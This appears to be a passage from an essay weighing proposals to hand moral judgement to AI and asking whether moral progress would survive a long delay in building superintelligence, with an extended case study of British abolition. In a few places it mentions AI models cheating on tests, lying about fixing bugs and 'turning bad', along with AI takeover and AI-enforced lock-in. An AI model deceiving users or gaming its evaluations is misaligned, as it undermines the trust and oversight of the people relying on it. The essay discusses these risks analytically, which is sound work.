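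He argues that people already know many things they cannot verify, for instance that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished. The example shows that people can know something they cannot check, but it is something everybody agrees on. Evolution never selected people for philosophy, yet they became capable of it as a by-product of general intelligence, so AI might too. But intelligent, well-read people still disagree about the moral questions that people would hand to AI, so general intelligence has not been enough for humans to settle those questions.

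His main proposal is an "escalating ladder". People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, until some systems surpassed them at philosophy. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on.

The human philosophers can check only the earliest generations of AI, so errors could build up in later ones, as they can whenever one AI system judges the next. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also have learned to rate that mistake highly. Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case grading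 their reasoning would never lead them to agree.

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed that developers train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another to simple general theories. Developers would test the systems on questions that people can check, in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the systems that did best about ethics.

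Forecasting contests would give people reason to trust the winners' general habits of thought, because a system that was overconfident or ignored evidence would probably lose. But two systems with equally good records could still disagree about ethics. One might treat a mouse's pain as mattering as much as a person's, while the other treats it as hardly mattering. They would make the same predictions about the weather, the economy and even the mouse's behaviour, so no forecasting contest could show which was right about its pain. Bentham's Bulldog admits that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

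He would combine several such methods and trust the answers they agree on. But as with human overseers, agreement is much weaker evidence if the systems share the same weaknesses. Systems that learned from the same human writing would be most likely to share the errors most human writers make, which are the errors a hand-off is supposed to correct.

### Letting AI map the arguments

Under a more modest proposal, people would keep the final judgement. A philosopher who now works on AI safety suggested to Dai that aligned AI systems need not have philosophical views of their own. They could help people by listing the possible answers to a question, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections and so on. Human philosophers can spend a lifetime working out a small part of such a list, and they make errors that later philosophers have to find.

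Dai replied that the map would grow too fast. If every argument has three objections and every objection has three replies, the tenth level alone has 59,049 entries. Somebody has to choose which branches to follow, which requires the judgement in question. People who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions. If technology were raising urgent new questions every week, many people would be tempted to skip the map and ask the AI for the answer.

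Even so, people can check much of a map like this. They can test whether an objection follows from its premises, and they can use a rival company's AI to search for objections that the first one left out. A map could still mislead by dwelling on one side, even if everything in it is true, but a rival has a good chance of exposing that. Making such maps seems the best use of AI in ethics for now, because people can inspect the work. But readers would still have the flaws that Dai describes, and they could ignore what they learned.

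### Does AI grow wise by itself?

David Dalrymple, who used to run a British government programme on safe AI, is much more hopeful. He believes that some moral claims are truer than others and that wisdom is the ability to perceive which ones are. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he puts the chance of AI causing doom at under 5 per cent, down from over 70 per cent in 2022.

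Dalrymple bases part of his optimism on research into how AI models represent good and evil. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent different kinds of good behaviour as connected, so training that improves one kind should improve the rest. In his view, learning from human writing leaves a model slightly inclined towards good, and training it to judge its own answers by moral principles strengthens that inclination. Rewarding a model only for passing tests has the opposite effect, because it can also pass them by cheating. He thinks the market will limit that kind of training, since customers don't want a product that lies to them.

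Customers can only punish faults they notice, such as a model lying about fixing a bug. They won't notice that a model has the wrong view of digital minds, and they may be pleased with one that shares their mistakes. The research on insecure code also suggests that a model has learned what people call good, which could include whatever people are wrong about.

Dalrymple's other evidence comes from years of conversations in which he probed new models for wisdom. He thought OpenAI's o3 was a pathological liar, but that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 were heading in the right direction. He considers two later models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, a step backwards. He admits that his evidence is too personal to pass on to anyone else.

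An AI model, Fable 5, wrote the introduction to that episode. It agreed with one of Dalrymple's moral claims, then pointed out that two theories predict this agreement equally well. Models may have grasped something real about goodness, or they may closely imitate what people approve of when they hear it. Such agreement therefore cannot favour either theory, however often someone observes it.

Dalrymple had debated this with Gabriel Alfour in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (Alfour and Dalrymple, 2026). Alfour argued that anyone who had discovered goodness should be able to answer practical questions, such as what to do about abortion or how to write a better constitution, and that AI models were not really helping with these. Dalrymple offered his own answers, giving abortion in the first few weeks almost no moral weight, and Alfour objected that it has weight for many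 people. Both had in effect accepted such questions as a test, but they had no way to check the answers.

Dalrymple said that existing benchmarks are poor measures of a model's grasp of goodness. He thought that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience with such models could get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. Alfour worried that people who spend that long with models gradually take on their associations and tastes. If so, more experience might make someone a less independent judge.

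Dalrymple hopes that many aligned AI systems will form a coalition with 5 to 31 centres of power, so that people don't have to rely on any single AI and a few bad members cannot take control. If 20 systems each have a one in 1,000 chance of turning bad on a given day, and their failures are independent, a majority will practically never turn bad together. He therefore wants the coalition to include systems from different companies and cultures. This would protect people better against one company's training mistake than against a moral error that all the systems share.

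### What the measurements measure

Several studies have tried to measure the quality of AI's moral judgement. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice on moral dilemmas from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. Participants rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's.

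In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more willing than people to put the common good before self-interest. But when following a moral rule conflicted with getting better overall results, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a further study, most models also leaned towards answering "no", while people did not. A model with this bias might say "no" if a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, and also say "no" if she instead asks whether to stay silent.

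Some philosophers would defend a preference for inaction because they think causing harm is worse than allowing it, but no moral theory can justify advice that changes with the wording of the question. Such inconsistency is one kind of moral error that people can detect without agreeing on ethics, and it supports Alfour's complaint that models give contradictory answers. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases mainly to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. This finding is a problem for Dalrymple's expectation that the right kind of later training will make models wiser, though he could blame how companies did the training.

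*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models reason as well as what they conclude. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 expert-written criteria for what good reasoning about each scenario should include or avoid. Models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they did on *MoReBench*. This supports Dai's fear that moral reasoning will not automatically improve as models' other abilities do. All three studies used models that companies have since replaced, so newer ones may do better.

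High ratings from readers are poor evidence that moral advice is correct. Suppose readers are right about eight moral questions out of ten. An AI that always agrees with them gets ten high ratings, even though two of its answers are wrong. An AI that answers every question correctly gets only eight, because it contradicts readers on the two questions they get wrong. Readers would prefer the first AI, and a company that trained its models on their ratings would gradually remove the only advice that could correct readers' mistakes.

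Replacing ordinary readers with philosophers would help with careless reasoning, but philosophers have shared blind spots too. Aristotle defended slavery, and a panel of his admirers might have marked down an AI that didn't defend it. Forethought's interview with Bentham's Bulldog raised a similar concern that people who reject moral conclusions because they sound weird could lock in something mediocre.

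Researchers could use history to partly check an AI's moral judgment. They could train a model only on texts written before 1700, when few writers condemned slavery outright, and see whether it came to condemn slavery through its own reflection. If it did so reliably, however they phrased the question, that would be much better evidence of moral insight than any reader's rating. But the researchers would be judging it by today's moral views, so they could test it only on errors people have already recognised.

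## Whether moral progress would continue if powerful AI were held back

People came to condemn slavery without help from AI. Ord and Dai both hope such moral progress would continue if humanity held powerful AI back, and Dai wants to protect the environment in which it has happened so far. But he finds the progress mysterious, and people can't be sure what to protect if they don't know what caused it.

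There are four main explanations:

- People argue about right and wrong, and the better arguments gradually win.
- Safety and good institutions make people more willing to care about outsiders.
- Wealth and technology make decent behaviour cheaper.
- Much of the progress was luck.

If past moral progress came mainly from argument, the priority during a long delay should be protecting free debate. If it came mainly from inventions that made it easier to treat others well, it might slow down once people stopped inventing things. Luck would be the most worrying explanation, because a long delay leaves as much time for bad luck as for good.

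*The evolution of moral progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2018) argues that moral progress depends on safety and institutions. It lists a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation alongside dangers that make people hostile to outsiders, such as disease and scarcity. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Buchanan and Powell's description of moral inclusiveness as a "luxury good", which is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. If they are right, the world would have to stay safe and fairly prosperous during a delay in AI for moral progress to continue. A ban meant to allow time for moral progress might hold it back if every country feared that its neighbours were developing AI in secret.

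### How Britain turned against the slave trade

According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), for most of the eighteenth century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all assumed it could not be changed. A small group in London began to campaign against it in the late 1780s. Within a few years, people all over the country were petitioning Parliament, and many were refusing to buy sugar grown by slaves. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire.

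The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy explains that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, though the claim about ideas lasted longer. Slavery was still profitable enough that the government gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he could think of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable.

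Brown also doubts that machines would have ended slavery. Slaveholders in various societies used enslaved people as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex, so a machine for picking cotton would have left much of the demand in place. He does not accept that people become more humane as they grow richer, since the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. The best economic argument he could offer, though he did not really believe it, was that growth gave a political voice to people who could afford to take part in politics but not to own slaves.

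The case that argument caused the change is also weaker than it looks. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that it takes little insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and that many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. He thinks the American Revolution made the difference by turning slavery into a political issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for it, and the British blamed American planters. In the decade after the war, opposing slavery became a way for Britons to show their virtue. It also required little sacrifice, because the plantations were overseas and signing a petition was easy.

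Many of the campaigners also wanted something for themselves. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was 23 or 24 when it began and expected it to make his name. Dai lists the desire for status among humanity's flaws, but here it served a good cause. That is encouraging, though people can also win admiration for serving bad causes.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* draws on Brown's work to argue that changing moral attitudes played a large part in ending slavery. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that his account leaves out revolution, war and payments to slaveholders. This is a fair objection to his account of why abolition succeeded. Enslaved people in Haiti began a successful revolution in 1791. A rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade members of Parliament that slavery endangered the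 colonies. In 1832, a reform of Parliament that had nothing to do with slavery weakened the slaveholders' allies. Moral argument gave the campaigners their aim, but their success also depended on revolts by enslaved people and a good deal of luck.

### Was abolition likely to happen at all?

Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition had been "very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says that it was not inevitable, but that he does not call it unlikely. The two statements are partly compatible, because he thinks the most surprising step was the start of a mass movement. Once campaigners were raising the issue in every generation, they were far more likely to succeed. They also made later movements more likely, including the one for women's rights.

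Patheos' *Branching Paths and Alternate Histories* argues that American slavery would have lasted only a decade or two longer without the Civil War, because international opinion would have made it unsustainable. That may well be true, but the British campaign against slavery had done a lot to shape that opinion by the 1860s. The argument therefore supports Brown's view that the movement was hard to stop once it existed, but doesn't show how likely it was to start.

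History offers only one trial of abolition. Brown believes that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or its force, so the later abolitions are not separate evidence. If an optimist expects abolition in nine out of ten reruns of history and a pessimist expects it in two, the one success favours the optimist by 4.5 to 1, which is useful but far from decisive. Even this ratio is probably too generous to the optimist, because people chose the example after they knew how it ended, and if slavery had survived they would have cited some other change as proof of progress.

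Luck is less of a problem for a long delay than for a short one. If a movement like the abolitionists' had only a 10 per cent chance of arising in any century, a fifty-year pause would probably pass without one. Over thirty centuries, the chance of at least one would be about 96 per cent. This is a good argument for Ord's patience if people keep the moral gains they make, but rare disasters also become likely over such a long period.

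### Farmed animals

Brown thinks eating meat is the best present-day comparison with slavery. People know it involves cruelty and that they could live without it, but they carry on because everyone else does. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* concluded from this that humanity's apparent moral improvement is "99% fake". In the reader's view, social expectations lead people both to say they oppose cruelty to animals and to pay for it.

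The number is rhetorical, but most of the explanations fit the case poorly. The arguments against factory farming are familiar and have changed fairly little. People in rich countries can most easily afford alternatives to meat, yet they generally eat more of it than people in poor countries. Many of these rich countries also have the safety and strong institutions that Buchanan and Powell consider favourable. Such conditions may be necessary for wider concern, but they do not seem to be enough.

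Animals are also worse placed than enslaved people were, because enslaved people could rebel, escape and describe what had happened to them. Animals depend entirely on others to speak for them, and so do people who have not yet been born, who have the most to lose from an irreversible mistake. MacAskill hopes that people will learn to care about future generations as abolitionists taught them to care about enslaved people overseas. How people have treated animals suggests that this will be hard when those who suffer cannot complain.

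Abolition was slow too, which offers some defence of Ord's optimism. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s, staged startling public protests against it, and people mocked him. Parliament passed its abolition law about a century later, in 1833, and campaigners for animals may now be roughly where Lay was. Technology could also make their task easier. Another of Dai's readers suggested that almost everyone could accept plant-based meat if it tasted just as good. If people gave up factory farming for that reason, billions of animals would benefit, but this would show only that people behave well when it requires little sacrifice. Technology may not make decisions about powerful AI easier in this way.

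### How the process could fail during a delay

Dai fears that, even if moral progress usually continues, a movement like China's Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) could seize power while humanity knows how to build superintelligence but is choosing not to. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's followers turned students against their teachers, destroyed temples and books, and punished people for disloyalty. Leaders of a similar movement would be sure of their values, so they would be tempted to build superintelligence at once and make those values permanent, even if haste made an accident more likely.

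Someone who discussed this with Dai replied that such episodes pass and the long-term trend then resumes. France, for example, abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802, and abolished it for good in 1848. But Dai pointed out that even a reliable trend doesn't help if a movement does something permanent during its few years in power. He also worried that new technology might keep such movements from fading as they used to.

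In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of his "Better Futures" essays, MacAskill explains why rulers' influence used to fade. Rulers die, they cannot fully control what the next generation believes, and they cannot make institutions follow their wishes after their death. Inventions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. He warns that the future may not stay this open, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. For example, powerful AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and a stored copy of the original system could check that its successors still obeyed that constitution.

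Holding back such AI would therefore keep most of the old limits on tyrants in place, which may be the best reason to expect moral progress to survive a delay. But other technologies could weaken those limits. MacAskill mentions the idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, treatments for ageing, which would make a long wait more bearable, could also slow moral progress. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* saw a possible advantage in preserving people at the end of their lives, since everyone would then have a personal stake in the distant future. Nobody knows whether this benefit would outweigh the harm from slower moral progress.

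A regime could also extend its hold on power in stages, which Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then for forty more. It might not need superintelligence to begin, since it could have a weaker AI talk to every citizen every day. No experiment has tested how such conversations would affect people over a lifetime.

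One of Dai's readers proposed a test for this kind of capture: if nearly everyone comes to hold values that the people of 2026 would hate, an ideology has probably taken over. But the same test applied in 1700 would probably have treated religious freedom and the equality of women as signs of capture. It would detect large changes in values without showing whether they were improvements.

Humanity might also stop waiting too soon. Dai considers the names "Age of Reason" and "the Enlightenment" examples of people overrating their own wisdom, and people in a later age could likewise overrate their readiness for powerful AI. A wait of thirty centuries would span about 100 generations of 30 years, and any one of them could end it for all the rest. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly declaring itself ready, the chance that all 100 would avoid this mistake would be about 37 per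 cent.

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that a short pause in AI development could lead to longer ones. The country that led in AI might pause for a month, use the time to discover how much it still had to work out, and then pause for longer. This is much easier to arrange than a ban lasting centuries, but the pause could end at any renewal. If a one-month pause had a 99.9 per cent chance of being renewed each month, it would have only about a 30 per cent chance of lasting a century. Lengthening the pauses would help a great deal, since eleven pauses, starting at one month and doubling each time, would cover 170 years. One commenter said that people who want fast progress may oppose even a short pause if they expect it to grow.

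### The arithmetic of a long delay

The table combines these dangers into a single rate, the chance per century that humanity goes permanently off course. The rates shown are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. Thirty centuries is about as long as the period of progress on which Ord bases his optimism.

| Chance of permanent derailment per century | Histories still on course after 10 centuries | After 30 centuries | After 100 centuries |
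|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

Modest assumptions are enough to produce the 5 per cent rate. If a movement like the Cultural Revolution took over a leading country once every two centuries, and one in ten such movements had a permanent effect, the rate would be about 5 per cent per century. If only one in fifty did, it would be about 1 per cent.

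A constant rate is probably too simple, since the Long Self-Correction is meant to make people less likely to go wrong. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent in the first century and each later century's risk is a tenth lower than the one before. About 62 per cent of histories then get through thirty centuries without derailing, compared with 21 per cent at a constant 5 per cent, and about 60 per cent never derail. Most of the danger comes in the first ten centuries, when people have corrected the fewest of their flaws. This fits Dai's fear about the early stages, and it makes early improvements much more valuable than late ones.

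Waiting to build powerful AI could be the better choice even if humanity had a low chance of getting through the delay, because building it sooner could also fail. If building it now had a 40 per cent chance of going well, and building it after thirty centuries of progress had a 90 per cent chance, waiting would be better as long as the risk of derailment stayed below about 2.7 per cent per century. Waiting would give a 67 per cent chance of a good result if that risk were 1 per cent, but only a 19 per cent chance if it were 5 per cent. Someone who expected the higher risk could still favour waiting two or three centuries, if people learned quickly enough in that time.

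### Would it be enough to keep errors reversible?

One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks that people only need to prevent the few irreversible mistakes, because trial and error will correct the rest. The commenter counts an AI takeover as one such mistake and the loss of species as probably another. On this view, getting better at correcting mistakes would still be useful, but mostly because fewer people would suffer before the mistakes were fixed.

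Abolition seems to fit this view, since Britain made a terrible mistake, survived it and changed course without first becoming wise. But traders shipped more than 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, and the harm to them could not be reversed. An error that is small and slow on the scale of a civilisation can still destroy millions of lives. People who care about those lives have a strong reason to want such errors corrected faster, even if humanity would eventually correct them anyway.

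Dai raises a deeper objection in his reply to Ord. He fears that humanity could drift into what he calls a "basin of attraction" that leads to the wrong values. Even if the drift is slow and each step is small, the result could be permanent. For example, a society that bans one unpopular opinion every ten years could easily repeal any one of these bans at first, but after two centuries there might be nobody left who wanted to.

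Ord expects people to notice traps that move this slowly. Whether they do depends partly on whose complaints they take seriously. Enslaved people knew from the first day that slavery wronged them, but Parliament took centuries to act. So for trial and error to work, mistakes must be small, and the people they hurt, or somebody on their behalf, must be able to object. Others must be free to listen and to change the rules. Free speech, elections and the right to move elsewhere all help make this possible.

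These protections would make most errors during a delay easier to correct. They would help less with the decision to end the delay and build superintelligence, because that change would be large and fast. People would have to get that decision right the first time, even if trial and error had worked well until then.
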